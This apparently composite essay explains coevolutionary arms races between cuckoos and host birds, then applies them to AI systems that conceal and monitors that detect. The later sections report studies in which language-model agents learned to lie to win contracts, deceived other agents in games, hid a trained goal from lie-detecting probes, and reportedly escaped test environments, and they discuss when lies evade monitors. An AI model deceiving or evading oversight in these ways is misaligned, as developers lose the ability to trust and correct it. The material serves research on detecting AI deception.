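where *w* measures how much difference the receiver tolerates. A perfect copy always succeeds, a copy that is off by *w* succeeds 61% of the time, and one that is off by 2*w* succeeds 14% of the time. The mimic gains by moving towards the original, and the original gains by moving away in either direction.

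In a contest of more against less, each side gains by having more of something. Here *x* might be the fineness of a forgery and *y* the sharpness of the receiver's eyesight:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-y)}}$$

Half the deceptions succeed when the two sides are evenly matched, and *k* sets how sharply that share changes as one side gains a lead. In *Coevolutionary Arms Races and the Conditions for the Maintenance of Mutualism*, Week and Nuismer (2021) apply the same distinction to species that benefit each other. A pair of species can be in both kinds of contest at once, since a host's eggs can change colour while its eyesight improves.

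### Why a chase can cycle, split or settle

Selection changes a trait at a speed that depends on how much inherited variation there is (*G*) and how steeply fitness rises with the trait. Suppose that perfectly matched cuckoo eggs would cost a host population a share *L* of its young. If the two species' eggs differ only slightly, and nothing else affects their colour, the host gets away from the cuckoo only if

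$$\frac{G_{\text{host}}}{G_{\text{cuckoo}}} > \frac{1-L}{L}$$

If cuckoos destroy the broods in 20% of nests, host eggs need more than four times as much inherited variation as cuckoo eggs. At 5% they need more than 19 times as much.

Egg colour also has other functions. If very dark eggs overheat and very pale ones attract predators, selection pulls both species back towards a middling colour. The chase can then go round in a cycle:

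1. Host and cuckoo eggs are both middling in colour. By chance, host eggs become slightly darker than the cuckoo's.
2. Hosts with the darkest eggs are best at spotting the cuckoo's, so host eggs darken, and cuckoo eggs darken after them.
3. Overheating stops host eggs from darkening further, and the cuckoos catch up.
4. Dark eggs now overheat without giving any protection, so hosts with paler eggs do best. Host eggs become paler until they pass the middle, the cuckoos follow, and eventually the chase turns back again.

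If the cuckoos follow fast enough, host eggs change little in step 2 and both species settle at the middling colour. If host eggs vary a lot to begin with, the population may split instead. Cuckoos that copy the average egg do most harm to hosts with average eggs, so the darkest and palest eggs both become more common. Cuckoos that copy either of these then do better than those that copy the average.

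Gavrilets (1997), in *Coevolutionary Chase in Exploiter–Victim Systems with Polygenic Characters*, found that a chase can cycle under a broad range of conditions. In most cases, the victim must have more to gain from winning or more genetic variation, and must also be under stronger stabilising selection, which favours intermediate trait values, than the exploiter. Without this selection to bring it back, the victim could stop at a colour that would reduce the exploiter's fitness more than copying it would help.

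Later models produced cycles more easily. Nuismer, Doebeli and Browning (2005), in *The Coevolutionary Dynamics of Antagonistic Interactions Mediated by Quantitative Traits*, let the amount of genetic variation evolve and found cycles without any selection favouring intermediate traits. Kopp and Gavrilets (2006), in *Multilocus Genetics and the Coevolution of Quantitative Traits*, found that contests tend to be less stable when more genes affect the trait. Since nobody knows how many genes control egg colour in most hosts, the models can't predict which species should cycle.

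*Co-evolutionary dynamics of egg appearance in avian brood parasitism* (Takasu 2003) presents a model in which the chase is only the first phase. Both species end up with a few distinct egg types, even if egg colours vary continuously at first. The ashy-throated parrotbill of southern China may be an example. It lays white, pale blue or blue eggs, and so do the local cuckoos. *Coevolution in Action* (Yang, Liang and colleagues 2010) interprets this as a split that coevolution produced in both species, and reports that cuckoos parasitised white and blue clutches at similar rates. Drongo and prinia eggs still vary continuously, so Takasu's result doesn't hold for every host.

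### How long would a cycle take?

When eggs come in distinct types, the most common type can keep changing. Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia*, modelled a small Asian warbler whose eggs are white or blue, with or without spots. In their main example, plaintive cuckoos parasitise 5% of nests. Hosts accept 80% of cuckoo eggs of their own type, 10% if either colour or spotting differs, and 1% if both differ. If mutation changes egg colour or spotting in more than about one daughter in 500, all four types settle at equal frequency in both species. If mutations are rarer, the types keep cycling, and Liang and colleagues think a rate of one in 10,000 is realistic.

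A version with only two colours gives an idea of the timing. Let *p* be the share of nests parasitised, *a* the average of the two acceptance rates (0.45 if hosts accept 80% of matching and 10% of mismatched eggs) and *s* the difference between them (0.7). Near equal frequencies, a full cycle lasts about

$$T \approx \frac{4\pi\sqrt{a(1-pa)}}{s\sqrt{p}}$$

generations.

| Nests parasitised | Length of a cycle | Size of the cuckoo's swings compared with the host's |
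|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 generations | 15 times |
| 5% | 53 generations | 7 times |
| 20% | 26 generations | 3 times |

The cuckoo population swings more because hosts judge every cuckoo egg, but only a fraction *p* of hosts receive one. Liang and colleagues found the same two patterns with four types.

Whether such cycles would last in nature is uncertain. In *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, Buckingham and Ashby (2022) reviewed 219 theoretical papers and found that cycles that die away in models with continuous time can last in models with separate generations. Letting population sizes change also tends to damp cycles, while chance events can keep them going. The model of Liang and colleagues has separate generations and infinite populations. If the two-colour version ran in continuous time, any mutation would make its cycles shrink. Real cuckoos fall between separate generations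 and continuous time, since they breed once a year but live for several years.

The model also predicts that the real birds' current state can't last. The warbler has all four egg types but the cuckoo is known to lay only the two spotted ones, so warblers with unspotted eggs should take over until unspotted cuckoo eggs appear and spread. Liang and colleagues suggest that such cuckoo eggs may exist but be too rare to appear in a small sample. Alternatively, the same cuckoo may also parasitise the common tailorbird, whose eggs are all spotted, which could favour spotted cuckoo eggs in a way the model leaves out.

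### What stops an escalation?

In a contest of more against less, neither side gains by turning back unless its weapons or defences are costly. Suppose that winning is worth *B* to each side and that a trait of size *x* costs $cx^2/2$. Each side does best when one more unit of the trait would cost as much as it brings in:

$$B\,k\,q(1-q) = c\,x$$

The same condition holds for *y* with the other side's *B* and *c*. If *k* is 1 and *B/c* is 4 for both sides, both escalate to a level of 1 and half the deceptions succeed, the same as if neither had escalated. If winning becomes twice as valuable to the receiver, its trait rises to 1.7, the deceiver's falls to 0.8, and 30% of deceptions succeed. In this model, the ratio of the two traits always equals the ratio of the two sides' *B/c*.

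Escalation can also turn into a cycle, since a side that has fallen far behind may do better to give up a trait with large drawbacks, and its opponent can then reduce its own. Such a cycle requires both strong selection from the contest and a pull towards some intermediate trait value. Unlike in a matching contest, the traits of the two species need not end up alike. Buckingham and Ashby note that growing drawbacks and physical limits may end an escalation in a stable state, a mixture of types or a fluctuation.

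### What tilts the balance?

Dawkins and Krebs based the life-dinner principle on a fable by Aesop in which a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Selection should therefore improve rabbits more than foxes. In the escalation model, the rabbit has the larger *B*.

Evolution depends on what a trait is worth over a lifetime, not on what is lost in a single chase. A fox that misses one rabbit goes hungry, but a fox that is slower than other foxes may miss most rabbits and starve. Many rabbits, meanwhile, may die of disease without ever having to outrun a fox. Some prey, such as coral snakes, can also kill the predator. In brood parasitism, the parasite has more to lose than the host in a single encounter. A cuckoo egg that fails to deceive its host dies, whereas a host that accepts it loses one brood and may breed again.

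**Rare enemies.** Every cuckoo is descended from cuckoos that fooled a host, but most reed warblers have parents that never had a cuckoo egg in the nest. In Britain, cuckoos parasitise only about one reed warbler nest in 17. Biologists call this the rare-enemy effect, and it is why *L* is small in the inequality above.

Weak selection still produces a defence if it continues long enough and the defence has only small drawbacks. A successful enemy also tends not to stay rare. As cuckoos multiply, *L* rises and hosts come under stronger selection, so the effect protects a parasite only while something else, such as a shortage of habitat, keeps its numbers down.

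Parasites usually have shorter generations than their hosts and larger populations, so they produce more useful mutations and lose fewer of them by chance. But The Molecular Ecologist's *Genomic data reveal links between demography and adaptation in experimental host-virus coevolution* (2019) explains that when hosts evolve resistance, the parasite population can collapse, leaving it with fewer mutations with which to recover.

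Cuckoos don't have the advantage of shorter generations or larger populations. Liang and colleagues assume that cuckoos and their hosts have similar generation times, and hosts are far more numerous where only a few percent of nests contain a cuckoo egg. Moths have much shorter generations than jays, but the jays that hunted digital moths kept up by learning, so an animal that learns within its lifetime doesn't need generations as short as those of the species deceiving it.

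The side with more inherited variation can respond faster, which probably helps prinias against cuckoo finches. However, *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* (Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues, 2022) reports that greater diversity among phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, held back the escalation between phages and bacteria.

A mimic succeeds less often when it must match more traits. If it is off by *w* in each trait, it succeeds 61% of the time when it must match one trait and 14% of the time when it must match four. The original can escape by changing any one trait, so the mimic has to keep up in all of them. A parasite with several hosts has a similar disadvantage, because copying one host may make its eggs a worse match for another.

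The mimicked species gains less from having many traits if the same genes or pigments control several of them. It may also face several enemies, and evolving to resemble one less can make it resemble another more. Unlike hosts, which can't choose their parasites, a parasite can leave a well-defended host for an easier one.

### Which races do hosts lose?

In a 2011 review, Kilner and Langmore identified five types of arms race between brood parasites and hosts. They judged that hosts are bound to lose two of them, meaning that the parasite typically gets past the host's defences.

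| Type of race | Can hosts win? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites' weapons against hosts' armour | Yes | Drongos attack cuckoos fiercely, but 17% of nests at one site still contained a cuckoo egg or chick |
| Stealthy parasites against hosts that try to expose them | No | Reed warblers mob cuckoos more, and reject more eggs, where cuckoos are common |
| Specialist mimics against hosts with varied signatures | Yes | Predicted rejection of parasite eggs is about 94% for drongos and 65% for prinias |
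| Generalist mimics against host signatures that force the parasite to specialise | Yes | Polish cuckoos lay one type of egg for two warblers and match one of them poorly |
| Parasites with little to recognise against hosts with simpler signatures | No | Gerygones in two studies never removed a real dark cuckoo egg, but some throw out the chick |

Work since 2011 supports their judgement on varied signatures well. Their judgement on hidden parasites has also held at the egg stage, but gerygones can lose at that stage and still defeat the parasite when the chick hatches. Their judgement on stealth looks too pessimistic for reed warblers, whose neighbours can raise the alarm about a cuckoo that a pair has not seen. There is little direct evidence on whether hosts can force a generalist to specialise, and the Polish cuckoos may be at an early stage of adapting to two hosts.

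Kilner and Langmore also described four outcomes for the host. It may resist the parasite successfully with one defence, build up several defences, accept the parasite, or tolerate it by breeding in a way that reduces the harm. They argued that the type of race does not determine the outcome. Parasites impose tolerance on hosts, while the other three outcomes depend more on the host's characteristics.

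A host can move between these categories over time. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen had two strong defences in the 1980s but accepted most foreign eggs by 2012. Of the possible outcomes, tolerance has the least support so far, because the later comparison of clutch sizes found no sign that hosts lay smaller clutches to limit their losses.

### Weavers on islands without cuckoos

If parasites keep a host's defences in place, the defences should decay once the parasites are gone. This can be tested with the village weaver, an African bird that the diederik cuckoo parasitises, because people took it to islands without cuckoos. Lahti (2005), in *Evolution of bird eggs in the absence of cuckoo parasitism*, compared the weavers of Hispaniola and Mauritius with those in the African regions they came from.

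Each female African weaver lays eggs with her own distinctive appearance. On both islands where weavers were introduced and lived without cuckoos, eggs had become more varied within clutches and more alike between females. A small founding group might have brought only a few egg types, which would explain why females differ less. But it would not explain why each female's own eggs became less uniform, so the loss of cuckoos better explains the whole pattern.

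The island weavers also rejected fewer foreign eggs. Cruz and Wiley, in *The decline of an adaptation* (1989), interpreted this as the loss of a defence that the birds no longer needed on Hispaniola, where weavers had arrived as early as the eighteenth century. Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, found that island and African weavers were equally good at rejecting foreign eggs once he accounted for changes in the birds' own eggs. The island birds could still recognise foreign eggs, but their own eggs had become harder to tell apart from foreign ones.

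This effect can be large, according to the signature formula given earlier. If the variation between females falls from five times to twice the variation within a clutch, a host that keeps the same rule accepts 50% of foreign eggs instead of 22%.

Recognition may have lasted because it does almost no harm when there are no foreign eggs to find, while other selection pressures act on egg colour. Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, found that both island populations had evolved more intensely blue-green eggs, and that in Africa, weavers in the sunnier climate had bluer eggs. Eggs that no longer need a signature may therefore be adapting to sunlight.

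The shiny cowbird, another brood parasite, reached Hispaniola in the early 1970s. According to *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008), Cruz and Wiley had found low rates of egg rejection among weavers there, but Robert and Sorci, and later Lahti, found that weavers across the island did not typically accept dissimilar eggs. The disagreement makes it hard to say how vulnerable the weavers were when the cowbirds arrived.

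### Prinias and cuckoo finches over forty years

The best long record of a race still in progress comes from southern Zambia. In *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012) compared older and newer eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia and its parasite, the cuckoo finch. A collector gathered the older eggs (128 prinia and 30 cuckoo finch) between 1969 and 2002, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Spottiswoode took the newer ones (about 300 prinia and 58 cuckoo finch) from the same area in 2007–2009.

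The range of egg colours was nearly four times as large in the newer eggs of each species, measured as volume in a bird's colour space and corrected for sample size. Olive eggs had become much more common among prinias, and cuckoo finches had switched from laying mostly red eggs to mostly blue ones. Prinia eggs were more varied than cuckoo finch eggs at both times.

The two species also seemed to be tracking each other's changes. Older cuckoo finch eggs matched the colour of older prinia eggs more closely than newer cuckoo finch eggs did (*P* < 0.001). Newer prinia eggs likewise matched newer cuckoo finch eggs better than they matched older ones, but this difference was barely significant (*P* = 0.048), and it was significant in only 26% of tests with equal sample sizes. Cuckoo finches matched the prinias of their own time less closely in the newer sample than in the older one, so the hosts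 seem to have gained an advantage in colour.

Cuckoo finches had improved their match in the contrast of their egg markings and in how evenly the markings were spread between the two ends of the egg. They had fallen behind in the size of the markings and in how much of the shell they covered, so neither species was ahead in every trait.

The main weakness in this evidence is that eggs may change colour in storage. Spottiswoode and Stevens measured 34 eggs before and after emptying them and found no noticeable change in colour, but this doesn't test the effect of decades of storage. If colours fade, older prinia and older cuckoo finch eggs would resemble each other more than either resembles fresh eggs, even if the birds had not evolved. The effect is probably small. In a study of finch and cuckoo eggs collected over 150 years, the year of collection explained only 1.2% of the variation in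 colour, though those were other species.

The colours also had a gap in the middle, as neither species laid eggs of the average colour in either period. This might be because average host eggs are exposed to parasites from every side of the colour range, which is the mechanism behind the split in Takasu's model. Spottiswoode and Stevens point out that the gap could also be a by-product of egg colours spreading outwards. Two periods are too few to tell whether prinia eggs are partway through a cycle or still expanding into new colours. By the two-colour formula, a full cycle at the 19% parasitism found there would take about 26 generations, so a large shift in 20 to 30 years is at least plausible.

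### Two finches and one cuckoo race

The brambling and the chaffinch are closely related European finches whose eggs cover the same range from blue to olive-brown. Some cuckoos lay eggs that look like theirs. Vikan and colleagues therefore thought that both finches had probably been important hosts in the past. Their study, *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* (2011), examined why the two now differ.

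Chaffinches return to the same places to breed, so an egg colour that works against local cuckoos can build up there. In Finnish Lapland, 39% of ringed chaffinches nested at the same site the next year. Only 11 of 1,945 ringed adult bramblings ever turned up again at the site where they had bred, and some bramblings move as far as 600 km between breeding sites from one year to another. Birds from places without cuckoos therefore soon dilute any local advantage in bramblings.

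Brambling egg colours varied little from place to place, and the cuckoos' eggs were close to the best possible match for them. Chaffinch eggs tended more towards two separate colour groups, as models predict for a host that is escaping a mimic. They also became less like brambling eggs towards the area where the cuckoos that parasitise bramblings are concentrated.

Vikan and colleagues suggest that past parasitism may have left this gradient. If so, chaffinches may have escaped a cuckoo race that still parasitizes bramblings, since cuckoos were using bramblings at one of the three sites studied, in northern Finland. But the researchers infer this history from differences between regions and don't date the changes in chaffinch eggs. Chaffinches also form several regional subspecies, so their eggs might vary between regions for reasons unrelated to cuckoos.

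### Bringing old enemies back to life

Some microbes and small animals survive freezing or lie dormant for years, so researchers can revive them and test them against enemies from other times. These time-shift experiments, which are impossible with cuckoo finches and prinias, should give different results for the two kinds of contest.

| Host tested against parasites from | Escalation | Matching chase |
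|---|---|---|
| Its past | Host does well | Host does well |
| Its own time | In between | Host does badly |
| Its future | Host does badly | Host does well |

Prinia egg colours fit the last column, since eggs from earlier prinias were a poorer match for those of cuckoo finches that lived decades later. But comparing eggs shows only how alike they look. An experiment with living enemies measures which side wins, and researchers can repeat it in many populations and keep others without an enemy as a control.

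The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do* describes an experiment that Papkou and colleagues published in 2019. They kept roundworms and a bacterium that kills them together for 23 worm generations, saved samples each week, and tested worms and bacteria from the beginning, middle and end against one another. Worms fared worst against bacteria of their own time, as expected if the bacteria keep adapting to match the current worms. The bacteria first evolved more copies of a piece of DNA that carries a toxin gene, then fewer.

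In the worms, however, none of the gene variants that spread in the first half of the experiment became rarer in the second, as they should have if the same defences had gone in and out of favour. Different genes seem to have mattered at different stages. The outcome of infections may therefore appear to cycle without any return to earlier genes. Similarly, prinias could keep escaping from cuckoo finches without ever returning to an earlier type of egg.

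Time-shift tests have also shown that a contest can change from one kind to the other. Buckingham and Ashby cite an experiment by Hall and colleagues in which bacteria and phages escalated at first and later fluctuated. They warn that fluctuation can look like escalation if researchers watch it only briefly, and this warning applies to almost every study of birds.

None of these microbes has to fool an animal that learns, so we can't tell from the experiments how much learning changes an arms race. In some models and experiments, either the host or the parasite drives the other extinct. Field biologists mostly study parasites that still have hosts, so they probably undercount the races that one side has already won.

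## What do these contests suggest about AI systems that conceal and AI systems that detect?

AI development partly resembles selection, because developers reinforce behaviour that scores well, decide which version to release, and often build the next version from the last. A version with aims its developers would reject does better in this process if it behaves like a harmless one whenever they check. Such a version is the mimic, a harmless system is the original, and the developers' tests and monitoring programs are the receiver. Training also rewards systems for predicting others, for example when they bargain or check another system's work. If concealment and prediction both improve from one version to the next, the outcome depends on which improves faster.

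Contests between animals can only suggest an answer, because the experiments on AI systems don't test the parallel directly. Most of those experiments also keep the concealer, the detector or both fixed.

### Did the detectors evolve too?

The simulation closest to the biology, *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023), set 40 digital predators against 400 digital prey. Each prey is a patterned disc on a photograph of leaves, gravel or a similar surface. Each predator is a small neural network that guesses where the most conspicuous disc is. In each step, three predators look at the same picture of three prey. If the best guess lands inside a disc, that prey dies and the other two produce a replacement whose pattern mixes theirs, with slight mutations. The predator with the worst guess may starve if it has caught prey in fewer than 40% of its last 20 attempts. Predators also learn during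 their lives from up to 500 pictures they have seen.

Over 12,000 steps, random patterns turned into camouflage that sometimes fooled a human for a moment, though Reynolds chose most of the published images by hand. Reynolds measured progress by how often prey escaped a fixed predator that never learned. In two runs on the same background, this score rose quickly for about 5,000 steps and slowly afterwards. The simulation shows that learning predators can drive the evolution of good camouflage, but Reynolds did not measure those predators' progress, so we can't tell whether they kept up with the prey. Bond and Kamil did record their jays' accuracy, which held up as the moths became harder to see.

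A second experiment, reported in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), used language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Agents built on six of these models bid for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, and the client saw only the bidders' claims. An auditor program with access to the profiles counted the false claims. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened, rewrote its own instructions and bid again.

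After this revision, the agents won more contracts and made false claims in more of their turns. When the rules allowed deception, the Qwen3-Max agent's share of contracts won rose from 12% to 56%, and its share of turns with a false claim rose from 70% to 82%. When the rules did not mention deception, the GPT-5 agent's share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of turns with a false claim rose from 64% to 78%.

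The detectors did not evolve, because the client was the same language model (GPT-4o) throughout. It had no way to check claims and never received the auditor's findings. The bidders were like cuckoos that have just found a host with no defences. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rarer alternative can displace it. The experiment can't support this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and the researchers didn't test whether an alternative could spread. None of the competitors was fully honest, either. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty often did well, and Gemini won every contract, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from it.

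In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained both an agent and a monitor that tries to catch it deceiving. The agent earns a reward for how its finished work looks. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and either accuses it of a specific deception or reports none. A fixed verifier then checks the monitor's claim. A correct accusation earns the monitor points and reduces the agent's reward, while a baseless one loses the monitor points. On a role-playing task, this training reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative method. The advantage persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

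Detection therefore gained when developers set up the contest in its favour, with a monitor that saw everything and learned faster than the agent. But these were small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The verifier also never changes, so an agent that found a deception the verifier could not recognise would go unpunished.

### Looking inside the deceiver

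A host can inspect only the outside of an egg, but developers can record a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word.

In June 2026, Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested whether activations differ between a system that lies and one that is simply wrong. Nyoma trained one small language model to answer questions correctly unless the question contained a trigger word, and then to answer wrongly. A second one learned to give the same wrong answers every time. For each answer, Nyoma arranged the activations in a table and calculated

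$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

where the values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the independent patterns that make up the table, from largest to smallest. *RR* is therefore the share of the activity that the eight strongest patterns leave out. It was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher in the system that had learned the right answers than in the one that had not, though both gave the same wrong answers.

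Nyoma also told three ordinary language models to lie as part of a story. In all 92 comparisons, the lie had a higher *RR* than the honest answer to the same question. In a bluffing game, telling two of them to make the lie sound natural did not help them escape detection.

These results are promising but limited. The largest system had 7 billion parameters, and the systems told only lies that Nyoma had trained or instructed them to tell. The method picks the lie out of a pair of answers to one question, whereas a developer usually has just one answer. Lying also required longer instructions, which raise *RR* by themselves. Padding the honest questions to the same length did not remove the difference in *RR* in the one system tested this way.

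Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, worked with much larger systems. They used 163,016 conversations to train probes, small programs that read activations and score how likely it is that the system holds a statement to be false. They tested the probes on agents doing computer tasks, including some agents that were also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. In one set of tests, a probe gave a randomly chosen harmful step a higher score than a harmless one 98.7% of the time. The best language model that read only the agents' actions did so 97.7% of the time. The probes generally worked better on larger systems.

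In one test, two AI systems gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one system and false for the other, and a probe told the two apart 99.5% of the time. The test has no equivalent among birds, since it would be like telling a host's egg from a cuckoo's when the shells are identical.

The probes caught most of one system's false denials in one role but missed nearly all of them in another. Researchers had trained the system to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. With the false alarm rate set at 2%, a probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, no more than the false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its normal role the system does not "believe" that it has the goal. A test in one setting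 can therefore miss an aim that appears only in another.

### Would catching fakes breed better ones?

When hosts reject poor mimics, the best mimics survive to breed. Training that penalises the lies a monitor catches could likewise leave the lies the monitor misses. But a cuckoo can't give up deceiving hosts, because it no longer builds nests or raises its own young, whereas an AI system can usually do the task honestly.

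Li and colleagues' scoring shows when honesty wins. Suppose a lie earns an extra reward *g*, the monitor catches it with probability *q* and wrongly accuses honest behaviour with probability *f*, and each accusation costs the agent *K*. Lying pays only if

$$q < f + \frac{g}{K}$$

If there are no false alarms and the penalty is twice the gain, lying is better than honesty when it goes undetected more than half the time. If the penalty is ten times the gain, lying must go undetected more than 90% of the time. Training should therefore favour honesty unless it produces lies that escape detection often enough, in which case it should favour those lies. A heavier penalty makes this less likely, but any lie that training still favours will be very hard to catch.

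Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified game and work out how reliable the verifier must be. The monitor scores 0 for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong and −*c* for a false accusation. If the verifier's score for each report can be off by up to *ε*, the correct report is certain to score higher only when 2*ε* is less than *c*.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, removed strategy from the problem altogether. In this simulation, each AI system is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value. Systems with higher test scores leave more copies. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If scores and values follow bell curves with a correlation of *ρ*, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

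$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

The share of beliefs that are harmful but score well is 25% when test scores are unrelated to true value and 10% when the correlation between them, *ρ*, is 0.8. Selection raised the average share from 25% to 35% because it removed beliefs that scored badly and spared harmful ones that scored well. When beliefs could also mutate, strong selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average true value was slightly negative.

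In another version, a cluster of deceptive beliefs supplied 10% of the starting pool, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The deceptive share grew by less than 22 percentage points, because the neutral cluster is centred so close to zero that some of its beliefs must also count as deceptive, which puts the starting share above 10%.

Better evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Combining them with mutation and tests that changed over time reduced the share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. But Eicher represents a better evaluator as a rising *ρ*, so the simulation assumes that evaluators improve and can't show whether real ones would. The simulated beliefs also can't respond to the tests the way a system that reasons could.

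### Would unpredictable variety beat accuracy?

Fork-tailed drongos can reject parasitic eggs that mimic their species' eggs almost perfectly because each female's eggs look different from other females' eggs. An evaluation that never changes is like a host species in which every female lays eggs that look the same. Developers could vary their tests so that a deceptive system can't tell which behaviour will pass.

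Testers would also have an advantage that drongos lack, because they can test an AI system many times, whereas a cuckoo's egg faces one host. Suppose there are 16 equally likely kinds of test and a system can pass 15 of them without revealing itself. It has a 94% chance of passing one randomly chosen test but only a 4% chance of passing 50 in a row, provided the tests have nothing in common. If they all look artificial, a system that notices this can behave well in every one, much as linked egg traits give a parasite several matches at once. Eicher's changing tests also did no good by themselves, and the average true value fell slightly.

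*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence that facing varied opponents helps. It used a language model to write and revise programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a shared memory. The evidence is indirect because the game involves combat, not concealment. A program evolved against a single opponent defeated or tied with, on average, only 27.9% of 294 human-written programs. When new programs also had to beat their predecessors, they became better against opponents they had never met.

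Training each program against up to ten predecessors, rather than only the latest, also produced 77% fewer cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A host meets only the parasites of its own time, but a developer who keeps old deceptive systems can train every new detector against all of them.

Programs from separate runs came to behave more alike, even though their code remained different. If detectors converged in the same way, a system that learned to evade one might evade most of them. Developers who want an unpredictable defence may therefore need to deliberately preserve differences between detectors.

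### Would rare deception escape?

When cuckoos are scarce, a host does best to tolerate eggs that look slightly odd. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring AI systems. The table applies the probe's results for business customers (94% of lies caught and 2% of honest denials flagged) to 100,000 conversations.

| Conversations with a lie | Lies flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
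|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,400 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 940 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in practice. But a developer can send a flagged conversation for a second check, whereas a host that rejects its own egg by mistake destroys it. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 69% of the conversations flagged twice would contain lies, even if only 0.1% of all conversations did. Two probes trained on the same data would probably share many mistakes, so the second check would help less than this.

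Developers can also seek out rare behaviour by creating situations that provoke it, much as researchers put dummy cuckoos on nests. And a program doesn't become less likely to flag deception after years without any, whereas many of the warblers at Wicken Fen seem to have lost their vigilance that way.

The people who pay for monitoring might, however. Hollinsworth and colleagues think cost is a likely reason why developers had not applied strong monitors to AI agents that recently escaped their test environments and broke into companies' systems. They present cheap probes partly as a solution. An AI system could also deceive rarely, only when it would gain most. A low rate of detected lies would then be weak evidence that the system is safe.

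### Would silence beat imitation?

A parasite with almost no scent gives an ant colony little to recognise. An AI system can similarly conceal something by withholding information or speaking vaguely, which gives a detector less to check than a false statement would.

Some AI systems deceive other agents, but this isn't a general rule. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which an informed agent can warn the others about a deadly room or leave them in danger. The informed agent deceived the others in anywhere from 6% of runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6). Grok mostly withheld what it knew, staying silent or endorsing a plan that put another agent in the room (69% of its runs). Opus and Fable proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% and 82% of runs, respectively.

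Evasion seems more typical than lying in Among Us, a game in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a text version for language models, in which players act privately and then meet to vote out a suspect. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites earlier research that found impostors in such games equivocate more than they lie outright.

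Probes that look for false statements can miss a system that conceals something by saying nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train theirs to detect misleading truths or omissions, but their method makes it harder to hide something this way. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves, and compared the probe's scores for the two. This gave the probe a statement to judge even when the system had not mentioned its side task.

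An ant colony can't make a scentless intruder produce a scent, so this inference from biology carries over poorly when detectors can question an AI system and read its activations. The detector still has to ask the right question. In long tasks, keeping false alarms down required asking specifically about a hidden side task, and a developer may not know what to ask about. The system with two roles was closer to a true blank, because with free users even a direct question about its goal produced no signal that the probe could read.

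### Who controls the contest?

Each time a host rejects a cuckoo's egg, it removes one of the less convincing mimics, so detection selects for better mimicry. AI developers can choose what to select for. They could run a probe without ever using its results in training, so that training would not directly reward systems for evading it. Using the probe to decide which version to release would still create some selection, but among a few versions rather than across millions of training examples.

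Changes also spread faster among AI systems than in nature. An inherited tendency to reject eggs takes dozens of generations to become common, even when cuckoos are plentiful. A developer can install a better detector everywhere at once. A deceptive system spreads just as fast, but its copies are identical, so a flaw that reveals one can reveal them all. Drongo eggs, by contrast, differ from one female to another, so a cuckoo egg that matches one clutch may not match the next.

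The same language model can also serve as both deceiver and detector. A cuckoo gains nothing from a warbler's eyesight, but a system that gets better at predicting what a monitor will notice also learns what to avoid. Shared training can also create shared blind spots. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested language models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, assuming that a monitor with the same background would not object to the false answers. Probes still distinguished the false answers from the true ones at least 98% of the time on all but the smallest system, although the researchers had trained the probes mainly on other kinds of falsehood.

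An AI system can reason about the other side, whereas a cuckoo inherits its egg colour and can't change it. Ying and colleagues examined the agents' reflections and found that Gemini had explicitly chosen to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. A system that can plan like this could change its tactics within a conversation, without waiting for a new version. Monitors can reason too, so reasoning speeds up adaptation on both sides.

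### Which ability gains?

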